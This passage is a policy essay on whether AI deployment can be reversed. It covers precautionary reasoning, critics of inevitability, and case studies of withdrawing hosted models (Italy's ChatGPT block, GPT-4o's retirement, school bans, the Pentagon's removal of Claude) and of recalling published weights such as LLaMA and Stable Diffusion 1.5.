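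A provider can limit a hosted model to one school in twenty, but it can't limit publicly downloadable weights this way, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. The argument for learning through use therefore usually supports hosted trials. It doesn't support publishing the weights unless some important harm appears only after publication. In a June 2024 article for Business & Finance, Gans himself preferred small-scale experiments to a pause, while granting that some effects of AI may be hard to reverse.

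Gans's model also has a single planner who notices the harm and acts on it. Real governments can learn from each other's experience, and Gans warns that each may then do too little learning of its own. He would also like public funding for unfashionable ways of building AI, so that a safer design is still available if the dominant one disappoints, which is in effect Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

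### Precaution, and losses on both sides

In law, acting before the evidence is complete is usually called the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Sunstein (2002) quotes in *The Paralyzing Principle*, says only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein considers such weak versions sensible. The strong version, as Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes it, would hold back an innovation until its creators could prove that it would cause no harm, even in theory. No developer of a general-purpose chatbot could meet that standard, nor could the makers of ordinary products such as kitchen knives.

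Sunstein, a legal scholar, has tried to make the principle more specific. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, with the amount depending on the case. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, and it expresses option value as a legal rule.

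His later essay, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Delaying an oil project by five years means five years without that oil. The loss of a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but nobody thinks the law should prevent it. A change deserves special care when it is large and bad as well as lasting.

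Delay can also do permanent damage. If a medical model would have caught some patients' cancers this year, approving it next year does not help those who have died. Sunstein finds the same problem in environmental law, where a rule against one lasting danger can increase another, as when a country that burns less coal builds more nuclear power stations. The release example already accounts partly for such losses, since waiting forgoes the 10 that a good model would have brought in the first period. That loss would have to be about 43, more than the model's entire later benefit, for irreversible release to be as good as waiting. A loss of that size is hard to believe for a model that writes advertisements, but possible for one that diagnoses disease where there are no doctors.

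A company that waits does not keep the option open for society if a competitor publishes an equivalent model the next month. If there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else will release one immediately and irreversibly, the expected value of waiting falls from 28 to 9.6, which is still more than the 5 expected from immediate release. Rivalry therefore makes waiting less useful to the public, but not harmful unless the rival is less careful or the company that waited loses something the public needs.

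Some defenders of precaution would not use expected values. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes AI as a prime case for the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. Supporters recommend the rule when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. In the release example, maximin rules out both irreversible release, whose worst outcome is −100, and release that can be withdrawn, whose worst outcome is −15, because waiting and never releasing the model each have a worst outcome of 0. It would do so even if the good state brought a benefit of a million, and it provides no reason to prefer waiting and learning to never releasing the model. Maximin is reasonable when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it means giving up little, which may be true of a model that could help someone make a biological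 weapon, but it is a poor general rule for chatbots.

Sunstein also describes a second meaning of irreversible loss, which no such table can capture. People who mourn an extinct species think that it was worth a great deal, but also that neither money nor another species could replace it. Someone might feel the same about a language that children stopped speaking because their AI tutors used only English. Sunstein does not think that this meaning dictates a policy, but a regulator who reports a single expected value leaves out something that some of the people affected care about.

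Critics say that precautionary rules suit generative AI badly. The think tank AEI (2024) argues that regulators designed their risk frameworks for older kinds of AI, and that rules for specific applications would manage chatbots better than general rules. This argument is close to the case for governing use, and it is strongest for harms that depend on the setting. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak form of the precautionary principle is compatible with the weak form of the opposing innovation principle, which warns against stifling innovation.

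### What each side must believe about learning

The case for delaying a release assumes that someone can learn something important without releasing the model, and will do so in the time gained. It is plausible that dangerous abilities can be studied this way. A laboratory can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have biologists judge the answers before the public has access. Whether anyone will do this work depends on money and staff. In the release example, waiting without learning is the worst of the four choices, so a moratorium with no research attached would be a mistake even for someone who is afraid of the technology. As Gans quotes it, the March 2023 open letter requesting a six-month moratorium did call for laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols.

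The case for early release as a way to learn depends on the important harms appearing only in use, and they often do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it on a large scale and build it into social and economic life. Economic Policy gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests cannot show how a generation of pupils will use a machine that writes essays.

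But early release also requires someone to monitor the effects and find any harm while there is still time to act. A school may need several years of examination results to see that its pupils read less well, but teachers can rebuild a course around a chatbot in one year. The harm would then become clear only after the chatbot had become hard to remove, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Comparing schools that use the chatbot with similar schools that don't would reveal the harm sooner, and some teachers would still know the old course.

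Staged release rests on the idea that a developer can learn a lot about a model from hosted use before deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer learns less about what strangers will do once they can alter the model. It can try removing the safeguards from its own copy in the lab, but it cannot try everything that thousands of people will think of over the following years, and by then they will have the weights on their computers.

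## The view that deployment is a choice and can be withdrawn

Penn and Özcan disagree about the law, but both assume that nobody can take back a model once it is released. Other writers reject that assumption, or at least its usual scope. They point out that people chose to put generative AI into classrooms, offices and search engines, and think people can choose to remove it.

### Three critics of inevitability

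*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) disputes an argument made in business, science, education and defence that the time for scepticism has passed and anyone who does not learn to use AI will fall behind. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, calls this misleading because the case for AI differs so much between fields. He finds AI promising in medical imaging and drug discovery. In universities, where teachers are giving up on telling whether students wrote their own essays, he asks what could justify abandoning writing as a skill. He grants that the argument has "real purchase" in national security, though he thinks it distracts governments from negotiating limits with their rivals. He concludes that people should adopt AI piecemeal. He also cited a July 2024 report in The Economist that AI had had almost no economic impact, but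 models have since improved too much for that report to support his case. The case for piecemeal adoption does not depend on it, since a company can profit from using AI to write software and still have no reason to let it choose whom to hire.

The journalist Garrison Lovely discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He thinks governments could order cloud companies to halt training runs that break safety rules, because the most advanced models need so many chips and the chipmaking industry is close to a monopoly. Governments could exempt any developer unable to spend more than $100 million on a single run. Lovely admits that nobody can rule out AGI over thousands of years, but thinks it matters a great deal whether it arrives in five years or a hundred. He also says people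 could keep using existing systems, so his argument concerns systems that have not yet been deployed.

Ewan Morrison (2025), a novelist, went further in the online magazine UnHerd. He wrote that societies have often withdrawn technologies after releasing them, and his first example is a fleet of battery-powered taxis that London scrapped within two years of their launch in 1897. He was confident largely because he believed that language models were a dead end and that companies would drop them for lack of profit. The taxis are a poor comparison, because by his own account they were expensive, unreliable and slower than horse-drawn cabs, while language models have become far more capable since he wrote. Morrison also concedes that the clean-up after AI would be "enormous".

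Between them, these writers make three independent claims: knowing how to build something does not oblige anyone to use it, calling a technology inevitable helps make it so, and the people who call it inevitable often gain if others believe them.

### Technological determinism and the historians

All three authors, like Narayanan and Kapoor, reject technological determinism and its conclusion that people can only adapt. The historian Barbara Hahn, in an article for the American Historical Association (2014), argues that technology has human causes, and that without them "it would have no history". Historians of technology also study failed inventions, because failures help to identify what a technology needs to work. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, gives the example of "agribusiness", a word that powerful Americans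 used in the mid-twentieth century to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress. The word helped to justify government efforts to centralise farming, and later subsidies for corporations, which an explanation based only on machinery would miss.

This is good evidence about how technologies come into use, but weaker evidence that people can get rid of them. Joseph Weizenbaum observed in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, yet nobody could remove them because too many people had come to depend on them. No law of nature had imposed those systems. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary recalls a complaint by Langdon Winner, a scholar of the politics of technology, that his colleagues'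 concepts were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for matters that people face now.

*Dilemmas of Determinism* attributes part of the disagreement between historians and the philosophers who once favoured determinism to the scale at which they study events. Someone who studies a single factory finds people arguing and choosing, but over a century the same events can look like a trend that nobody chose, particularly where companies or armies compete and those who refuse a useful tool lose ground. The historian Thomas Misa recommends studying institutions larger than an individual and smaller than the state, according to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* Schools, hospitals and government agencies are about this size, and they make most decisions to adopt or drop a chatbot.

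### Whether ability creates an obligation

Dotson argues that if "can" implied "ought", people would have to build every feasible invention, yet many promising ones have come to nothing. Lovely notes in The Guardian that the computing power to train GPT-2, an early text model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but people did not know whether it was worth doing. The same example shows why it is hard to go back, since people now know that it was worth doing and a law cannot undo that knowledge.

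People who call AI inevitable usually argue that refusing to use it puts a person at a disadvantage, rather than that anyone has a duty to use it. A student who writes every essay unaided may get lower marks than classmates who use AI. A rule for the whole school removes that disadvantage, at least among its own pupils. The reversal that Eisikovits describes worked this way. Smartphones had come to seem a fact of life, but school districts across the United States began to ban them as data emerged about harm to teenagers' mental health. Under a school-wide ban, a pupil without a phone misses fewer messages because classmates don't have phones either.

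Chatbots are harder to ban than phones because, as Oppermann warned, pupils can use them elsewhere. A school that wanted its pupils to write unaided would also have to move the writing into the classroom.

Refusing to use a tool does not stop others from using it. A man who gives up chatbots keeps his own practice in writing, but a fraudster can still phone his mother using a cloned voice. Weizenbaum called it "thoroughly immoral" for a scientist to argue that someone else will build a system anyway. This judgement about the scientist's responsibility may be right even if the prediction is true, but lawmakers still need to know whether someone else will build the system.

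### Whether the prediction fulfils itself

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, told the Carnegie Council that policymakers treat AI like the weather. They think they can only deal with the consequences, as people do by carrying umbrellas. Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, described the same attitude in 1972 as a "self-fulfilling dream". According to Dotson, citizens and officials who believe that technology follows its own course conclude that government should help people adapt to it. Nobody then steers the technology, so the choices of those who build it shape society, which seems to confirm the belief.

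The atomic bomb is a strong example, because a mistaken belief that a rival was ahead helped to produce it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. The United States set out to build one first. Zachary notes in Technology and Society that Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when, or even whether, anyone would have built the bomb if the Americans had not.

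For AI, the evidence is thinner. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and argues that senators adopted the industry's belief in inevitability. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told them that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Leach pairs this with a similar remark by Senator Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have learned it from Dally's testimony. Leach is more persuasive about Sam Altman, who said OpenAI could either release its systems gradually, so that people could get used to them, or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. He didn't include the option of not building it.

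At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." His reason was that the industry was like a gold rush with few law enforcers, but as chairman of a subcommittee he was in a position to propose more. No pause followed. It is unclear from the transcripts whether this was because senators expected a pause to fail or because they didn't want one.

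Belief in inevitability does not always discourage lawmaking. Zachary's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who in October 2025 described AI as a force that would transform the country, then proposed higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour working week without loss of pay. These measures would help people live with AI without restricting it, much as Dotson would expect. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) traces very different policies to the same belief: people who fear catastrophe ask for centralised control, while those who want to speed AI up reject regulation.

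Expectations about whether AI can be reversed can influence what companies build next and what schools and agencies adopt, but they don't affect copies that already exist, such as a file stored on ten thousand hard disks.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

Eisikovits advises readers to notice who calls AI inevitable, because AI companies make money from its adoption. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transformative effects as central to the companies' pitch to investors. Altman wrote in 2024 that the path from sand to computer chips to AI might be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) points out that he chose the word "fact" when he could have written "decision" or "investment".

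Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. A locksmith who hopes to sell a customer a new lock may well be right that her old one is easy to pick. The critics also have something to sell. Lovely has written a book, *Obsolete*, which Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviewed.

Lovely asks why anyone would bother to persuade others that something is inevitable, and suspects that many who do so know better. But people may also give such warnings to help others prepare, as when someone who expects a flood tells the neighbours to carry their furniture upstairs. It is more useful to ask whether the speaker could make the prediction false. A company that says its own hosted chatbot can't be withdrawn is wrong, because the company can stop hosting it. When the same company says that a competitor will offer something similar, its self-interest is a reason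 to check the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on the competitor.

### What withdrawal achieves when copies survive

An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, counts Lovely among the prophets who set humans against machines. It replies that the wide use of AI "is already a fact" but that people still design its uses. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people who can decide what AI is for can also decide not to use it to mark examinations.

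Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide who receives benefits, then goes back to having people decide. Thousands of strangers may still have the same model on their laptops, but this doesn't affect claimants because those strangers can't refuse them money. The harm came from the office's authority, so it ends when the office stops using the model, except for past mistakes, which the office can correct with back payments.

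Companies can also withdraw generative AI from their products. Morrison complains that Google and Bing put AI answers at the top of their search results. Google and Microsoft could remove these answers, and people who never asked for them would probably not download a model to get them back. With most products, most people don't care enough to change the default setting, so they get whatever the company chooses.

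Withdrawal of this kind does nothing about fraud, hacking or fake pictures, because the people who cause those harms want the tool and will look for it. It also resolves only some complaints. If the school in the earlier example drops its chatbot, the parent who objected to chatbots in the classroom gets what he asked for, but the novelist's book remains in every copy of the weights. An institution must also be able to do the work without the tool, so a welfare office that has dismissed its caseworkers will have to hire and train new ones before it can withdraw.

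### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence can reduce it:

1. When a provider switches off a hosted model, do people stop, or do they move to a substitute? Penn expects them to move. Eisikovits's example of the phone bans suggests that a local rule can change behaviour even while the product remains on sale.
2. Can anyone recall a published model, along with the fine-tuned and distilled models that others have made from it? Penn and Tse think not. Morrison's hope of corking the genie requires either a recall or a general loss of interest.
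3. Can a developer remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, or only suppress some of its outputs?
4. If removal fails, can the developer build a comparable model without the disputed data, and at what cost?
5. Will courts and regulators order companies to delete models, and can such an order reach copies that other people hold?
6. Have societies restrained earlier technologies that were as useful and as easy to copy? Lovely and Morrison say that history is on their side. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear controls depended on a scarce material, and that AI has no equivalent.

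Other questions would remain even if everyone agreed on those answers:

1. If some copies will survive, is it still worth withdrawing the rest?
2. Is irreversibility a reason to leave the technology alone and punish misuse, or to demand more evidence before the next release?
3. How much should a developer, or a school that buys its product, have to spend on keeping a way back that it may never use?

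## Whether a hosted AI service can be switched off

The provider of a hosted model can shut it down for everyone. The provider can also stop only part of the service, because a request usually shows the account, the approximate location and the requested model.

| Action | What the provider changes | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block a country | Refuses connections that appear to come from there | People whose connection appears to come from elsewhere |
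| Restrict an age group | Refuses accounts that belong to children | Children who borrow an adult's account |
| Remove a function | Turns off one feature, such as summaries of search results | Everybody, for other purposes |
| Roll back a version | Sends requests to an earlier set of weights | Everybody, with the earlier behaviour |
| Retire a model | Stops offering it in a product | Customers of any other product that still includes it |

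A government usually has to order the provider to switch off a hosted AI service, or order internet companies to block it. A school or employer can block the service on its own devices without asking the provider. None of these steps deletes the model's weights, so whoever takes one can usually reverse it quickly.

A provider may be technically able to shut down a hosted model but unable to do so in practice. Customers may object strongly, or the model may be part of other software that people want to keep.

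### What the incident records show

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, identified 91 cases from 2016 to 2025 in which an organisation had stopped building or using an AI system or had decided not to build it. In 77 of them, the organisation had already deployed the system. The cases come from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh selected the 143 entries in which the field describing the developer's or user's response contained one of thirteen terms, such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". After reading the details, they dropped 52 of these, some because they did not concern an AI system and others because the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back.

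Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. Of those, 41 involved bias or discrimination and 41 involved privacy or security. Outside feedback, such as anger on social media, criticism from advocacy groups and press investigations, contributed to 48 cases. Legal concerns contributed to 38, with data protection law and rules for fields such as housing and hiring prominent among them. Development problems, mostly poor system performance, contributed to 26 cases, and a lack of money or other resources to only 4. A case could have several causes. The paper's summary table gives slightly different totals for some causes, including 37 for legal concerns and 45 for outside feedback.

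These cases show that organisations do withdraw AI systems after deployment. But they cover many kinds of AI, including an algorithm for transferring teachers in Italy and another meant to predict criminality, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. One of the cases is Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University. Critics feared that it would spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

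Because a database of controversies will naturally contain many ethical complaints, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. Respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have been abandoned but weren't. Problems in development figured in 14 of these 17 cases, ethical concerns in only 3 and legal concerns in 1. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, had been deployed.

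The 91 cases make up 4.3 per cent of the repository's entries. This figure doesn't measure how often attempts to withdraw AI succeed, since many systems may have stayed in use because nobody in charge wanted to stop them. The study also can't show how often a suspension lasts, because it left out systems that had returned. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but continued running them in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and appointed a new board for it years later. Chappidi and Singh conclude that abandoned systems are likely to come back.

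### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy. Italy was the first Western democracy to do this, according to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*. The block was brief, but because it was sudden and affected only one country, it gave economists an unusual chance to see what happens when people lose a chatbot. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that people throughout Italy were already using ChatGPT widely when the block began.

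*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian software developers fell by about 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. Italians also searched more for VPNs, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Over the working week, these searches were 20.6 points higher on Google's relative scale than trends in other countries would have predicted. They jumped on the first working day and fell over the next three. Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches fell because users soon found a way back to ChatGPT, although people who gave up would also have stopped searching. AtlasVPN estimated that VPN traffic from Italy rose by 400 per cent, but it sells VPNs and had an interest in a high figure.

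If the developers recovered because they were using ChatGPT again, the recovery doesn't show how well they could work without it. Later estimates of the initial loss are also smaller. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined only the first week, to reduce the effect of people bypassing the block, and found that productivity fell by 8.7 per cent. If output had halved for two days out of five, the week's total would have fallen by 20 per cent, so the two results are hard to reconcile, though the studies may have measured different kinds of work.

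Kreitmeir and Raschky revised their earlier account in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). For a short time during the block, less experienced developers produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at more routine tasks. This was possibly, they say, because ChatGPT was simply a distraction. They also note that many organisations forbid VPNs on their devices and networks, so people may have got round the block mostly at home.

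Together, the studies suggest that the block lowered some programmers' output for a few days and did not lower others'. A block today would probably do more harm to their output, because they now give much more of their work to much better models. It would also be easier to get round, since anyone who lost one chatbot could switch to another.

### OpenAI's two attempts to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers asked for the old model that the company restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

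OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. The company announced the withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February. TechRadar reported that by then OpenAI believed its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had dealt with most of the complaints, and that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT has several hundred million users, that is several hundred thousand people. One proposed petitions. Others began building their own versions of the model, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

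OpenAI had the same technical control over GPT-4o in August as in February. But in February it gave two weeks' notice, had better replacements, and far fewer people still used the model. The retirement removed GPT-4o from one product, while OpenAI kept it running for programmers through its API, the interface that connects other software to its models.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that less than a month later, the company also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, even though it had just cited that model as a reason users no longer needed GPT-4o. Providers evidently withdraw hosted models when it suits their business, so they can't easily argue that a regulator who orders a withdrawal is asking for something impossible. They can still argue that the withdrawal would be costly or unwise.

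### School bans and Google's response

The two largest school districts in the United States have banned chatbots twice. Los Angeles first blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City did so in January 2023. These first bans were easy to impose but did not last. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy by August.

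A second round of bans came in September 2026. New York banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade, when they are about 14, and allowed older students only a limited set of approved tools. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2026) puts the number of students affected at nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the city's enrolment. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices that covers all of its students, about 378,000 according to Mills Rodrigo.

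Victor Lee, who studies AI and education at Stanford University, doubts that schools can simply switch off generative AI. He and other experts say in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that it is now part of graphics programs, translation tools, software that reads text aloud, and Google Search. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above their search results, but a student can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page. Lee thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems for students. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is in everything. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

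A ban on every such tool would also have drawbacks. Some educators told Axios that sweeping bans could remove tools that are useful, for example, to students with special needs (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). A narrow ban on essay-writing chatbots avoids much of this problem.

Google then made it harder for schools to refuse AI. In November 2026 it announced that Search and its chatbot Gemini would be off for school students until administrators turned them on (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). Google did not offer Search without AI. Chris Phillips, its vice-president for education, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students in schools that ban AI would lose access to Search (AsiaOne, 2026, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*). Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board,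 accused the company of trying to hold school districts "hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

Google chose to add AI summaries to a search engine that had worked without them for more than twenty years. Others can partly remove them. In the Los Angeles school district, the summaries had disappeared from searches on school devices by 16 November, three days after the school board's AI committee met. The district probably used another company's filter, and Fairfax County in Virginia has developed its own software to do this. Both methods depend on how Google builds its results page, so Google could presumably break them by redesigning it.

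Some districts are also considering leaving Google altogether. That would be difficult because Google's Chromebooks are the most widely used student laptops in the country, and many students and teachers rely on its programs for classwork and homework. Hundreds of Google employees have signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI while keeping Search.

Public opinion has changed more than the technology since the first bans collapsed. In March 2026 New York proposed looser rules that would have left most decisions to individual teachers, but it shelved them after parents protested. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district backs down again. A ban now has strong support but is much harder to carry out than in 2023, when the districts could easily block the tool but soon stopped wanting to.

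### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The company had refused to lift restrictions on its model Claude, fearing the military might use it for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, but missed this deadline because Claude was part of several systems, the South Korean outlet iNews24 reported, citing the BBC. One of them was Maven, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. By early October the department had stopped using Claude.

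The removal happened in stages. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models in October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic challenged its designation in court, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a government victory on 25 September.

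A determined, well-funded customer needed about eight months to stop using a hosted model. Anthropic could have ended the service far sooner, as it showed in June when it withdrew two models from all users. Work that depended on Claude would then have stopped before the department had a replacement.

The department never meant to give up generative AI, and it expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI as it moved away from Anthropic. Penn predicted this kind of substitution. It happened because the department objected to one supplier's terms but still wanted what the model could do. Changing suppliers would not let the military avoid a law that barred it from using any AI for a particular task.

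### What people lose when access ends

The Pentagon's delay came from software, which engineers can rebuild around another model. A school that relies on Google has a similar problem, but it must also move its lessons and train its teachers. In both cases someone can list what needs replacing, estimate the cost and set a date.

People who grew attached to GPT-4o can't solve their problem this way. The psychologist in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones", and even a better model may not be a substitute for these users. Output figures like those from Italy would not measure their loss. That loss gives a provider a reason to announce a retirement early, even when very few people still use the model.

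Lost skills are harder to detect because people may not notice the loss until they have to work without the tool. *The enrichment paradox* predicts that recovery would take centuries, but that prediction depends on a doubtful assumption. The Italian studies offer some evidence from people who lost access. At first sight it is reassuring, since the developers recovered within days and the less experienced ones did better than before.

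That evidence covers too short a period to settle the matter. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months when Italy blocked it, and most of the developers had presumably learned to program without it. A 12-year-old who has written every school essay with a chatbot may never have learned to write one alone, so if the service were switched off, the school would have to teach that skill from the beginning. *Beyond Code* does measure developers' learning of new skills, but a single week is far too short to reveal a slow decline.

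A better test would let one of two groups of students with similar ability use AI for a year, then have both groups write without it. If the AI group caught up within a term, a school could adopt a chatbot knowing that dropping it later would do only modest harm to students. If the gap lasted for years, being able to turn off the software would help those students much less.

New York's ban may allow a rough version of this comparison, since the city also plans AI pilots in some schools. But the pilot schools may differ from the others in ways that affect how well their students write. Students whose schools block chatbots can also still use them at home, much as the Italians used VPNs to get around their block, so the group meant to work without AI may be using it every evening.

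## Whether published models and their offshoots can be recalled

A provider can switch off a hosted model because the weights never leave its own computers. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control in stages, and different people can stop the model from spreading at each stage.

| Stage | Who can still stop it | What remains if they do |
|---|---|---|
| People download the file | The developer or the hosting site, by removing the page | Every file that people have already downloaded |
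| Others repost it | Each site that holds a copy | Copies on private disks and file-sharing networks |
| Users fine-tune it | Each site that offers an altered version | Altered versions elsewhere, often under new names |
| Another company distils it | The company itself, or whoever runs the model it is copying from | Models that have already learned from the answers |
| Outputs spread across the web | Whoever runs each website | Saved copies, and later models trained on the text |

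Developers can take only the first step on their own. The steps below it require help from third parties, and developers have had mixed success in getting it.

### Taking copies down

In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a link to the model on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to download by torrent. A torrent shares a file directly between the computers of people who have it, so no single host can remove it.

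On 20 March 2023 a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice accusing a project called llama-dl of hosting LLaMA or helping people to download it (Meta, 2023). Other users had made their own copies of the project, known as forks, and GitHub records which project each fork comes from. When a project and its forks number more than 100 and the complainant alleges that most of them infringe, GitHub applies the notice to them all, so this notice covered 403 projects.

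GitHub could do this because it had a record of which copies came from which. Nobody keeps such a record for copies shared by torrent or stored on private disks. In June 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that the full model had appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

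Meta could at least argue that it had never allowed anyone to pass the weights on. A developer who publishes a model under a permissive licence has already allowed everyone to copy it, so would find it hard to send such a notice.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is closer to that case, because its maker, Runway, published it deliberately in 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked the hosting site Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's discussion page *Legal issue(s)* records that the site did not know what the two companies had agreed, so it flagged the model and waited for a formal request. Stability's lawyers then withdrew the demand.

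Runway itself removed the model in August 2024. Hugging Face had counted more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, the most for any image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal came days after a researcher asked Runway why a model implicated in making child abuse images was still available.

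The same file is back on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers what the uploader describes as the exact original, with an identical hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly the same. Another user, flishh, describes *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* as a mirror of the page that Runway took down. When IEEE Spectrum's article appeared, a second large site, Civitai, was still offering the model and hundreds of versions derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

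Six million downloads could leave more or fewer than six million copies, because one program may download the file every time it starts on a new machine, and one person may pass the file on to a hundred others. Even if each download left one copy and a recall reached 999 in every 1,000, about 6,000 would remain, and anyone who had one could post it again. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), advises governments to base their actions on a detailed understanding of real-world deployment, which download counts cannot provide.

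Removing the original page still had some effect. Anyone who followed old instructions, or ran a program that fetched the model from Runway's address, had to look elsewhere. That probably put off some casual users, but it is unlikely to have stopped anyone who wanted this particular model to make illegal pictures, since a search would have turned up another copy.

### Altered copies under new names

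Fine-tuning makes copies harder to recognise. A site can use a list of hashes to block exact copies of a banned file, but any change to the weights, even a harmless one, produces a different hash. For example, Comfy-Org offers the original model alongside a version in a more compact number format, which a list containing only the original's hash would miss.

After Civitai deleted many fine-tuned models that generated the likenesses of real people, users reposted them on Hugging Face, a competitor, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the files dull names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity would find nothing. The people who had saved the models also built a separate website where visitors can enter a deleted model's old name, link or hash to find the new copy.

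The recall may not have failed completely, because Hugging Face can use the archive to find the files just as strangers can. It could go through the list and delete every copy hosted on its own site, though not the copies on private disks. Recalling altered models from public websites therefore depends largely on how much work the sites will do and how often they will repeat it.

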